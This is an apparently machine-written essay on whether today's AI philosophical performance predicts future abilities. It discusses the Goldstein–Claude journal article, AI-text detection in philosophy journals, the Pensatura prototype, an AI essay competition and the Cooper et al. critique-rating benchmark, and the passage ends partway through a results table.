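# Are the philosophical capabilities of current AI systems a useful guide to what future systems will be able to do?

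## What exactly is being inferred from what?

An AI system's philosophical capability is its ability to explain philosophical positions, judge arguments, raise objections and produce original philosophy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only recently began to write philosophy that a professional might read to the end, and philosophers disagree about how good it is. Both sides also use it to predict what future systems will do. Sceptics take a bad machine-written paper as a sign that machines will never do real philosophy, while enthusiasts take a decent one as a sign that much better ones are a year or two away.

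We could use the performance of current AI systems in philosophy to forecast how well future systems will do philosophy, or what they will be able to do in general. Good evidence for one forecast may be nearly worthless for the other.

### How developers build and test language models

A language model is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages in making one. In pretraining, developers give the network text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and have it predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct token a higher probability. The pretrained network can continue almost any text plausibly,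 but it does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers make it usable by training it further on sample conversations, and then on people's rankings of its answers.

Much of posttraining is reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, each gets a score, and the algorithm changes the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check. An automatic check needs a checkable task, one whose result a computer or a person can easily and reliably mark right or wrong, such as a formal proof or a program with tests. Training on checkable tasks in this way led to the "reasoning" models that appeared from 2024 on, which write out long working before they answer, and to much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

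Most philosophical questions are what *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls conceptual questions. People have no accessible correct answer to check against and no agreed method for finding one, but they can make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether anyone has free will. The question of whether a fast algorithm exists for factoring large numbers is not conceptual, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it.

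Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark score is evidence of ability only under certain conditions. The test must have construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure; a philosophy exam that rewards a confident tone has little. The test must also be hard enough to distinguish the best systems. It is saturated once those systems score near the maximum or do work that graders can no longer tell apart. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, retries and human help that testers use to get a system's best performance. Millière and Buckner add that a model may do well because its training text contained the test items or something close to them, and may do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Both good and bad scores are therefore only defeasible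 evidence of competence.

### Four parts of philosophical capability

Explaining positions is the part that depends most on knowing the literature. A system does this when, for example, it fairly sets out what compatibilists believe about free will and who has argued against them. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) introduced a tool by two philosophers that does this on a larger scale, using AI to review the literature on a philosophical topic. They made it partly because general chatbots may draw on odd or even imaginary sources.

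Judging arguments means telling good reasoning from bad, including bad reasoning that looks good. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which someone claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is tempting but wrong, because reporting someone else's moral belief is not making a moral claim. Three human experts gave it overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the second premise makes a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this objection between 0.95 and 1.

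In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models raise objections to definitions of everyday concepts. Against the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, a model offered the stressed professional poker player, who is not enjoying the poker but is still playing a game. All five human raters accepted that objection, but most objections fared worse. In a sample of 60, the raters accepted 32% on average, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had written the objections and also served as a judge, accepted 60%. The humans often disagreed with one another too, but when a human and the model disagreed, the model was nearly always more lenient. A system can evidently produce many objections and still be too lenient in judging them.

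Original work is a thesis or argument that adds something to the literature. The usual example is an article, written mostly by Claude, that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published in July 2026. The article discloses Claude's part in it, and Svensson (2026) points out in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* that the journal knew how the text had been produced. The listed author is the philosopher Simon Goldstein. According to the account in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, the human contribution included the thesis, some of the arguments, edits and corrections, and Goldstein compares the role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. With that much human help, the article is better evidence of what Goldstein and Claude can do together than of what Claude can do alone.

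AI capabilities are uneven, or "jagged", meaning that a system can be far better at some tasks than at others that people find equally hard. For example, AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* notes that earlier language models played chess somewhat convincingly but were abysmal at tic-tac-toe. So although a person who explains Kant well can usually also spot a bad argument about Kant, we can't safely assume the same of an AI system. The claim that "AI can do philosophy" is too coarse to use as evidence without specifying which part of philosophy and how much help the system had.

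### Four inferences

People who cite philosophical performance as evidence about the future make at least four different inferences from it:

1. From present to future philosophical ability. Systems do philosophy at a certain level now, so later systems will do it at that level or above.
2. From philosophical ability to general ability. A system that does philosophy well is probably capable at much else, and so are its successors.
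3. From the past rate of improvement to the future rate. Systems got this much better in three years, so they will get about that much better in the next three.
4. From present failures to a lasting limit. Systems cannot do this now, so systems of this kind never will.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a modest inference from present to future ability, ranking current models above most undergraduates and below doctoral students and expecting later ones to resemble extremely sharp philosophers without necessarily settling the big questions. At its weakest, this inference requires only that new models keep the abilities of earlier ones, which is not guaranteed. Cooper and colleagues note that training a model more heavily to please its users could worsen its judgement, and that safety training could make it worse at questioning widely accepted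 ideas. In their data, though, newer models were typically better than older ones from the same company.

Inferring general ability from philosophical ability requires that different skills be connected. If a single statistical quantity, called a general factor, accounts for much of the variation between systems across many different tests, then a philosophy score is also evidence of ability in programming and chemistry. The connection may be stronger in one direction than the other. For example, everyone who can translate Homer can read the Greek alphabet, but not vice versa. Bentham's Bulldog considers the reverse question of whether general superintelligence would bring philosophical excellence, and thinks either answer is possible.

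Projecting a rate is riskier. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, describes it as a common ground for optimism. The argument is that the technology is improving so fast that in a few more years its papers will meet the standards of top journals. This is extrapolation, an inference about cases outside the observed range, in this case systems not yet built. It requires a scale on which the rate of improvement can be measured, but "undergraduate, then doctoral student" gives only a ranking, not the distance between levels. It also requires the causes of past improvement to keep working. A regime change, meaning a change in how developers build or train systems that breaks a past relationship between measurements, would make the projection unreliable even if every past measurement was right. Strohmaier has some sympathy for the projection but bases the case for AI-driven philosophy on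 what existing models could do if people ran them at a much larger scale.

The sceptical position that Strohmaier describes starts from present failures. On this view, a model asked for a philosophy paper produces underwhelming work or needs so much guidance that the effort hardly seems worthwhile. The prose is bad, and the ideas tend to be minor technical points. Drucker and Mahowald's results could support the same argument. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly attacked and repaired a definition, the share of objections that were valid by its own lenient standard fell from 69% at the first step to between 17% and 30% in the second half of the run. In longer runs with a mixture of models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, with no gain in accuracy after the first two rounds. These results show a real weakness in those models, but inferring a limit from it requires a reason why more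 training, better prompting or a different design would not remove it.

The way developers train models does not supply that reason by itself, because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Some people argue that models only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because pretraining rewards only next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument also leaves out posttraining.

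Progress in mathematics undermines the bare form of the argument from failure, that AI systems will always fail at what they fail at now. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 337 results on open mathematical problems. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, quotes an engineer as saying that in two years reasoning models went from being incapable of basic arithmetic to solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The engineer exaggerates how low the starting point was, but anyone who had taken a chatbot's arithmetic errors for a permanent limit would have been badly wrong. It doesn't follow that the philosophical weaknesses will also disappear, since training can check a great deal in mathematics but little in philosophy.

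Some failures are also more likely to last than others. *AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley, 2026) invites essays that are mainly the work of AI, along with reports on how the entrants produced them. A commenter on the announcement predicted that the winning methods would patch faults that AI companies will fix anyway, rather than improve philosophical competence in ways that still matter in five years. If that is right, many of today's failures are little evidence of a lasting limit.

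One of these inferences can hold while another fails, as Cooper and colleagues' experiment shows. They had models rate objections to philosophical positions and compared the ratings with a human expert's. The models ranked in roughly the order one would expect from general tests, so for that group of models (all from 2025 or earlier) philosophical judgement was a fair sign of general ability. They then compared pairs of the same or closely related models with and without "thinking", the extended reasoning that helps so much in mathematics, and found that it made little difference. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's error rate went from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes were within the margin of error, and random guessing scores 0.173 on the same measure. Their best guess is that companies train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the benefit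 does not carry over to philosophy.

If the guess is correct and all future progress were to come from more training of that kind, philosophical ability would stall while other abilities kept improving, so projections from past improvement in philosophy would fail. A high philosophy score could still identify the generally stronger models, so the inference from philosophical to general ability would hold. The two best judges in the comparison, GPT-5 and o3-pro, were reasoning models, which is slight evidence against the guess.

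### Who needs an answer

People who forecast AI progress have plenty of data from mathematics and programming, where computers can mark the answers. They have much less on work that is harder to mark, such as choosing which research question deserves a year of effort or deciding whether a policy is fair. Philosophy is an extreme case of such work. If systems are improving at it, progress extends beyond checkable tasks, but if they are not, a forecast that generalizes from mathematics scores to all of AI leaves out a kind of work where progress is missing.

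Other people plan to rely on the systems. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) presents Pensatura, a prototype that aims to provide "philosophy on demand" for consequential decisions. In Clay's example, an AI laboratory must decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own evaluations. Passing those evaluations cannot settle the question, because what a pass permits depends on further arguments about risk, responsibility and delegation. Bentham's Bulldog considers larger decisions, and thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI systems able to get the important moral questions right are possible in principle.

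A mistaken forecast poses a particular risk for anyone with plans like these, because they may never find out that they trusted a weak moral adviser too much. With a weak theorem-proving system, they would find out when the proof failed to check.

### What would make the evidence a useful guide

Philosophical performance is a useful guide to a future ability if learning about the performance would change a reasonable person's forecast of that ability, and if the new forecast would be better than one based on other evidence alone.

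The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, helps us judge whether the evidence should change a forecast. Suppose the hypothesis is that AI systems will write philosophy as well as the best humans within ten years, and the evidence is that a current system, under close supervision, has written a publishable article. If such an article would be about as likely today whether the hypothesis were true or false, the ratio is close to one and the forecast should stay where it was. A heavily supervised article probably has a ratio only modestly above one, since we would expect a few even if AI systems level off as competent assistants. The ratio would be higher for an article that a system had planned and written alone and that specialists felt obliged to answer.

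Evidence can have a high likelihood ratio and still add nothing to what a forecaster already knows. If philosophy scores matched general rankings perfectly, they would be excellent evidence of general ability, but a forecaster who already had the general rankings would learn nothing from them. The more closely philosophical performance tracks performance elsewhere, the better it indicates general ability and the less it adds to general scores. For forecasts of philosophical ability, by contrast, evidence from philosophy itself is most useful where general scores fail to predict that ability.

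The likelihood ratio also depends on who is judging and by what standard. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reports on a small three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars. As these scholars recognised more formal competence in AI systems, they also drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been learning something, since people often discover what they value in philosophy by reading a text that lacks it. But a forecaster who hears "still not real philosophy" from the same person in 2023 and again in 2026 cannot tell whether the systems failed to improve or the person's standard changed. If the person would have said it in either case, the likelihood ratio is close to one. Judges' verdicts would be more useful for forecasting if they wrote down their standard before reading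 the essays and kept applying it alongside any new one.

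## What philosophical work have AI systems produced so far?

### The article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

The fullest public record is of an article that Simon Goldstein, of the University of Hong Kong, produced with Claude for *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Goldstein narrowed the topic, approved the drafts, and supplied the thesis, some of the arguments and various corrections. Goldstein says Claude did the rest, including most of the writing.

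Choosing a thesis is a large part of writing a philosophy paper, because philosophers discard most of the theses that occur to them as false, already defended, or uninteresting. Claude started with a thesis already chosen. It is harder to judge how much Goldstein's corrections contributed. If he fixed a few misdescribed sources, he contributed little, but if he removed a fallacy from the central argument, he may have turned a hopeless article into a publishable one. Svensson notes that Goldstein also included a report on how he and Claude had worked, which is more than most authors who use AI provide.

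The editors accepted the article knowing how it was produced. It mentions Claude in the acknowledgments but does not list it as an author. Svensson reports that Jason Brennan, the editor-in-chief, explained in an email that the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems as authors or co-authors. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, says that the journal published the article to start a debate, and quotes Brennan as expecting that readers' arguments might inform whatever policy the journal adopted. This makes the acceptance harder to interpret. Editors who wanted a debate about AI authorship might have accepted an article they would otherwise have found slightly too weak, or they might have been stricter than usual because they expected hostile readers.

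The project did provoke debate after Goldstein described it on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, on August 13, and by late September the post had over 340 comments. By Svensson's account, some commenters agreed with Goldstein that philosophy aims to discover truths and that philosophers should use AI if it helps. Others were angry enough to talk of resigning and moving to the woods to write with pen and paper. Most of this was about what philosophy is for, and tells us little about what Claude can do. Many people did complain that the article itself was wordy, complicated and clumsily written. Svensson replies that this is hardly a new problem in philosophy, which is true, but it is still a fault in the article. A published reply that found a mistake in the argument, or built on it, would be more useful for forecasting than several hundred comments on the prose.

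Svensson also responds to the common criticism that AI only repeats old ideas in new words by asking how many human philosophers have had an entirely new idea. Much of the profession's work is interpretation, analysis and overviews. The Goldstein article can't show whether AI only repeats old ideas, because the thesis came from Goldstein.

Later in August the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Seth Lazar, an associate editor, shared the new policy, and Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes its reasoning. According to the policy, journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. There are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to identify talent, so the journal should protect its role in identifying talent. On this reasoning the editors would have to reject even a brilliant machine-written article.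 Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that the journal *Ethics* also refuses submissions authored or co-authored by AI, but on the ground that AI tools cannot take responsibility. Neither ban is based on the quality of AI philosophy, so neither is evidence that it is poor. The bans will make the evidence worse, though, because authors who rely heavily on AI now have a reason not to disclose it.

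### The Dennett experiment

A few years earlier, researchers were still asking whether a machine's answers to philosophical questions could pass for a particular philosopher's. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and trained it further on the writings of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes how they put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model. They then asked 425 participants to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

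People with no background in philosophy did hardly better than that. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well above chance, but they still mistook a machine's answer for Dennett's on about half the questions. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, says the experts were less able to tell the answers apart than anticipated.

The experiment measured how closely GPT-3's answers resembled Dennett's, not how good they were. A model that has picked up his vocabulary and favourite ways of arguing might sound exactly like him while making a bad point. Conversely, an expert might recognise the real Dennett by a joke, even where GPT-3's argument was just as good. Humans also contributed to the answers indirectly, because although nobody had to give GPT-3 a thesis for each question, its training text was full of Dennett's theses.

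Goldstein used Claude, a general-purpose model, whereas Schwitzgebel and colleagues had needed a version of GPT-3 specially trained on one author. The result was an article for a professional journal, and readers argued about whether it was worth publishing, a harder standard to meet than passing for a human's work. Lazar, whom Weinberg (2026) quotes in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, takes it for granted that AI systems can write a superficially plausible philosophy paper in one go. Editors and referees now have to find out how well such papers hold up under scrutiny, often without knowing whether an AI wrote them.

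### What editors and referees see

Strohmaier mentions in passing that journals receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes an editorial by Udo Schuklenk, an editor of *Bioethics*, about a batch of ten or more submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated content. Nothing in them made much sense, and the senders often gave false university affiliations. Schuklenk suspected that they were mainly testing whether the journal could detect such papers. If so, they had no reason to get good philosophy out of their system, and the batch is poor evidence of what the system could have done.

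More informative reports come from a discussion among philosophers under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* Kenny Easwaran, who edits a journal and believes that a worthwhile AI-written paper is possible, suspected that about a dozen submissions were AI-written. Only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. He identified another only after a referee had commented on it. The papers would carefully set up a formalism and never use it, or promise an argument and never give it. Easwaran still often found an interesting idea in them. About half the papers seemed to argue that AI systems cannot be knowers or give testimony.

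Daniel Greco had seen papers that looked like AI, both as an editor and as a referee, but had not yet come across a good one. They went on for pages saying very little, or had other serious problems, so he could recommend rejection without mentioning how they were written. Graham Harman had reviewed an article in which at least half of the sentences were essentially lists of terms separated by commas.

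In the same discussion, David Sobel asked whether anyone had read a paper that was surely mostly AI-written and otherwise good enough for a legitimate journal. Brian Weatherson was fairly sure he could get a model to write a discussion note of 1,000 to 1,500 words of acceptable journal quality, "with a bit of work". A full paper of 8,000 to 10,000 words seemed further off to him, because it is hard to get models to make the long-range connections that readers expect at that length. Philipp Stehr pointed to the political theorist Yascha Mounk, who claims to have generated a good political theory paper more or less from scratch. On a first look, Stehr didn't think the paper was great, but he could imagine it getting past the referees of a low- to middle-ranking journal.

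Easwaran's and Weatherson's observations point to the same weakness, a failure to connect distant parts of a paper. A formalism introduced on page 3 is forgotten by page 12, or an argument promised in the introduction never appears. This finding is more useful than "the papers are bad" because it is specific enough to check whether the next models have the same weakness. It also suggests what Goldstein may have contributed, since someone who supplies the thesis, keeps the topic in focus and reads every draft is well placed to notice these failures.

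Editors' general impressions may mislead us, though, because editors notice AI writing when it is bad, and nobody knows how many better AI-written papers they have read without suspecting anything. Easwaran argues that if a paper looks real throughout, makes a point and gives some argument for it, a human is almost certainly thinking about the project. That is probably right about most current submissions. But an editor who reasons this way could never discover a good AI-written paper, since they would take its quality as evidence that a human was behind it. Jade Schiff objected that the inference will become less reliable as AI improves.

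Editors and referees don't always agree on which papers are AI-written, either. The discussion began when an associate professor became completely convinced, after about 20 minutes, that a submission was mostly or entirely AI-written, but the journal's editor was not convinced. The people who submit such papers are also an unrepresentative sample of users. Philosophers who could tell a model exactly what was wrong with a draft, and make it try again, can usually write papers without it. Many of those who submit the first draft they get may be unable to tell that it is bad. In most of these cases only the submitter knows how much a human contributed, and the quality of the submissions may reflect the submitters' judgement as much as the models' ability.

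### How much AI text gets published

Max Noichl, of Utrecht University, used a detector to avoid relying on human suspicion, which has its limits. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, collected papers of at least 1,500 words from 2021 onwards. They included 196 from *Philosophers' Imprint* and 372 from *Ergo*, two well-respected, free-to-read journals, as well as 4,723 from the PhilSci-Archive and 29,954 from PhilArchive, which are both preprint archives.

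The detector, MELD, is an open-source neural network trained on texts of known origin. It scores each token by how closely it resembles typical human and typical AI writing, and the user decides how high a score counts as AI. Noichl set this threshold separately for each collection, at the level where the detector would wrongly flag 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022. Practically all of those papers should be human work, since ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. By that standard, around 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves AI text.

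Chance errors alone would produce a figure near 1%, so something has clearly changed since 2022. A little of the rise could come from people who have started to write like the AI prose they read. MELD also misses some AI text. Its developers report that it catches 99.7% of AI texts at this threshold, but they measured this on their own test data, and Noichl suspects that it does less well on text from the newest models than Pangram, a commercial detector that would have cost about five dollars per paper. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) reports Noichl's warning that the figure depends on the choice of detector and threshold.

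The bigger problem for our question is that the 12% measures how much philosophers use AI, and is almost no guide to how well AI does philosophy. Noichl was looking for any text that a model had written or processed, so a philosopher who writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it can count the same as one who types in a title and submits whatever comes back.

Noichl's finding that AI text appears fairly often in decent journals casts some doubt on the editors' reports. Easwaran thinks that no paper actually authored by AI gets past the editor's initial screening. Both could be right if the published AI text comes mainly from translation, polishing and drafting under close direction. Rob Hughes, another participant in the refereeing discussion, expects roughly this pattern in ethics and related fields. He thinks a publishable paper written entirely by a model is very unlikely,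 but interesting papers that are mostly human with some AI editing or additions are very likely. But if models wrote much of the argument in some of the published articles, editors have missed the better cases and formed their opinion of AI philosophy from the worse ones.

More honest disclosure of AI use would help to settle this. In a post linked by Weinberg (2026) in *Mini-Heap*, Amos Wollen complains that some people publish articles without disclosing that they used AI. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) cites damage to an author's reputation as one reason for staying silent. If authors with good AI-assisted work have the most to lose by admitting it, the openly labelled examples will be an unrepresentative sample, and perhaps a poor one.

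### A system built for philosophy

Most of these cases involve general chatbots that were not designed to write philosophy papers. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building a prototype, Pensatura, to find out what happens when many AI tasks are organised around philosophical work. These tasks include investigating sources, developing arguments, examining objections and putting together an overall answer.

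The system keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. For each argument, it records the premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, which can be challenged separately. In Clay's example of a research system that helped to design its own evaluations, an objector could accept that the system passed them and still dispute the inference from passing to greater authority. Recording arguments this way could also help with the weakness that Easwaran and Weatherson describe, since a program can find an unused premise more easily in such a record than in 10,000 words of prose.

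Pensatura also uses Lean, a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check, on arguments it has put into formal terms. This catches invalid steps but not false premises. For example, Lean could confirm that if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and she believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, then he ought to. It could not check whether all her beliefs are true. Most disagreement in philosophy is about premises, or about whether the formal version captures what the original argument meant, so Lean checks a fairly small part of the work.

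Clay estimates that Pensatura currently uses around 2 billion tokens a day, about the length of 150,000 journal articles, and expects it to use hundreds of billions a day by the end of March 2027. The human contribution is in the design. Clay and Ontiveros chose the kinds of task, what a recorded argument must contain, and the first questions, which concern the ethics and epistemology of AI autonomy in research. Clay finds the prototype more impressive than anything imaginable in 2019, but this is a developer's opinion of their own system. Clay also asks philosophers to help work out the conditions under which its philosophy would count as a success. Until they have done so and judged some of its answers, Pensatura is evidence of what people are trying to build, but only weak evidence of how well it works.

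### The AI Philosophy Competition

The contest for mainly AI-written essays will soon give philosophers better evidence. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the organisers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore, want to assess AI's philosophical capabilities in a way that other philosophers can inspect. The rules of the *AI Philosophy Competition* allowed each entrant to submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic and to give the AI some guidance. Entrants had to explain in a methodology report how each essay was produced. The organisers initially named twelve judges, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Branden Fitelson, Easwaran and Greco. The deadline was October 31, 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

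The methodology reports may be more valuable than the ranking. The best essay would be much more impressive if it came from a single short prompt than if its entrant had spent a month rejecting drafts, and we can seldom tell which happened from an ordinary journal submission. The organisers have set aside $5,000 for creative methods, nearly as much as the $6,000 for the top three essays, so entrants had a reason to describe unusual methods in detail. However, the reports rely on entrants' honesty, and someone who had rewritten half of an essay by hand would have a motive not to say so.

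In a blog post also called *AI Philosophy Competition*, the philosopher Brian Leiter approves of the judges but thinks they lean towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect language models to do better. Entrants who saw the list of judges may have chosen topics to suit them. If an essay in formal epistemology, which studies belief and evidence with mathematical tools, wins first prize, it will be reasonable to raise our estimate of what AI can do in that field, but the win would be much weaker evidence that AI can interpret Hegel or tell when a moral theory has missed what matters in a situation.

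A first prize also only means that an essay beat other essays written mostly by AI. The ranking would be the same whether the winner was poor or better than most of what the judges read in journals. Readers will learn most if the judges say how the best essays compare with human work and whether they would have recommended any for publication.

### What a published paper shows

Refereeing is designed to decide whether a journal should print a particular paper, not to test what its author can do, so referees don't need to know how many failed attempts came before it. If a model writes a publishable paper once in every two hundred tries, someone can generate two hundred papers, find the good one and submit it. Readers of the journal can't tell from the published paper whether the model succeeds that rarely or every time. A controlled test can fix the number of attempts in advance, which a journal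 has no reason to do.

Finding the good paper is also philosophical work, and at present a human usually does it. The models in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment accepted far more objections than human raters did, which suggests that a model choosing among its own two hundred papers might well choose wrong. If later models become good judges of their own drafts, they could produce good papers regularly even with a low rate of success, though this would take a lot of computing. Improving models' judgment could therefore matter more for their future philosophical output than improving their writing.

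The human contribution to AI-written philosophy is hard to measure, even when the author is open about it. In a post that Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) discusses, Schwitzgebel doubts that even experts know everything that shapes their choice of words. An author who approves an AI's sentence would often have phrased it a little differently, and so conveyed something slightly different to the reader. On this view, approving a sentence contributes less than writing it. But supplying a thesis or rejecting a bad argument may contribute far more than the number of words suggests, so the share of the text that AI wrote is a poor measure of its share of the philosophy.

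Acceptance is a noisy signal too. Journals reject many competent papers, so a rejection does not show that the model is incompetent. An accepted paper may have had careless referees, or referees who used AI themselves. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) notes that the profession has already seen AI-written referee reports.

The Goldstein article is evidence that a model can write most of a publishable philosophy article when an expert supplies the thesis and corrects the errors. It does not show whether a model could have found the thesis or noticed the errors without Goldstein. More articles of the same kind, written with the same amount of help, would add little. We would learn much more if authors supplied less and less while the quality stayed the same, but we could only see this if they reported what they supplied.

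## What do tests of philosophical reasoning measure?

A test can give every system the same material, instructions and number of attempts. Marking the answers is difficult because experts in philosophy disagree about them. Some researchers have experts rate the arguments, while others use only philosophical questions that have an answer key.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues chose to use ratings of arguments. Nobody can mark a model right or wrong for accepting utilitarianism, but people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree about whether a particular objection to it is any good. One familiar objection, for example, is that the theory fails when infinitely many people are affected. This is a sensible reply to someone who defends utilitarianism without restriction, but it is nearly irrelevant if they have defended it only for finite cases. The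 researchers assume that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the rater can see what the argument responds to.

The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts that each defend a position. The largest group came from books, and others came from blogs, magazines, students' coursework and language models. The texts cover decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, and the researchers deliberately added some critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed. Six people then gave 1,458 ratings, and each rating of a short item took about 5 to 15 minutes.

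Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how well the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the proportion of the critique that is true. Other scales cover clarity, irrelevant padding and whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and there is also an overall mark.

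Suppose someone argues that a conclusion is 75% likely because there are two independent ways for it to be true, each with a 50% chance. A critique that attacks only one of these ways has a centrality of one third, because without that way the probability would fall by a third, from 75% to 50%. If the critique is only half convincing, its strength is 0.5, so it refutes half of one third, or one sixth, of the position. Raters often divide the credit between centrality and strength differently, so the researchers use only the product when they score models.

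A critique can score very well on one scale and badly on another. One text in the dataset is an argument for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, on the grounds that it lets them express their preferences honestly without thinking strategically. One critique of it is that a voter who likes A and B almost equally and hates C still has to think strategically about whether to vote for both. Four raters gave this critique at least 0.96 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, since the point is true but leaves most of the case for approval voting intact. A model that rewards any true and clearly written objection would rate this one too highly.

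### What went wrong with Aunt Dahlia

The separate scales help show where Claude Opus 4 went wrong about Aunt Dahlia. The bad objection was that the premise reporting her belief that Bertie ought to marry Madeline already contains an "ought". All three experts rated this objection 1 for centrality, because the argument would fail if that premise really made a moral claim. They rated it between 0 and 0.1 for strength, because the premise makes no such claim. Opus 4 agreed about the centrality but rated the objection 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

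In its working, Opus 4 wrote that the premise describes what someone believes, which was the fact it needed. It still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Many bad attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" do hide an "ought" in a premise, and Opus 4 seems to have applied that objection to an argument that only resembled them.

Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that putting worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. Some of the weakness therefore came from how the models were prompted, and a score from the plain prompt understates what the same model could do.

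### How the error score works

The main measure looks at pairs of critiques of the same position. Suppose the expert gave the better critique an overall mark of *a* and the worse one a mark of *b*. The model's error on that pair is:

- 0 if it also gives the better critique the higher mark;
- (*a* − *b*) / 2 if it gives both the same mark;
- *a* − *b* if it gives the worse critique the higher mark.

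The researchers average these errors over all pairs for each position, then over all positions. Reversing two critiques that the expert marked 0.45 and 0.43 counts as an error of only 0.02, which is sensible because a gap that small may be noise. Reversing the good and bad objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument counts as an error of 1.

Over 856 pairs, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080 (95% confidence interval ±0.016), compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Random guessing gets about half of the pairs wrong, so a judge who got every pair wrong would score about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore did much better than chance, but it still made roughly 23% of the possible error, where a guesser makes 50%.

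OpenAI's o3-pro scored 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090, too close to GPT-5's score to say which model was best. Larger differences are more reliable. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.146, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.158, which is barely better than guessing.

Because this measure uses only the order of the marks, it misses some serious errors. Opus 4 gave the bad Aunt Dahlia objection 0.9, but if it gave the good one 0.95, the ranking score would show no error. Cooper and colleagues also use a second measure, which compares the model's marks directly with the expert's. GPT-5 does best on that too, at 0.211, but some other models rank differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at ordering critiques (0.118 against 0.143) but worse at marking them (0.375 against 0.318).

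The right measure depends on the use. To pick the best of ten objections, a model only has to rank them correctly. To decide whether its own paper survives an objection, it has to judge accurately how good the objection is, and Drucker and Mahowald's models were too lenient. However, comparing marks directly also penalises a judge who understands every critique but marks generously. When the researchers applied a common version of this method to the overall marks, only a few of the best models did better than an imaginary judge who gave every critique the average mark, a bit over 0.3.

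### The comparison with and without "thinking"

The full comparison of models with and without extended thinking covers ten pairs. Lower scores are better.

| Model or pair | Error without thinking | Error with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 ± 0.017 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 ± 0.017 | 0.094 ± 0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 ± 0.016 | 0.112 ± 0.021 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 ± 0.019 | 0.111 ± 0.019 |
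| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 ± 0.020 | 0.118 ± 0.018 |
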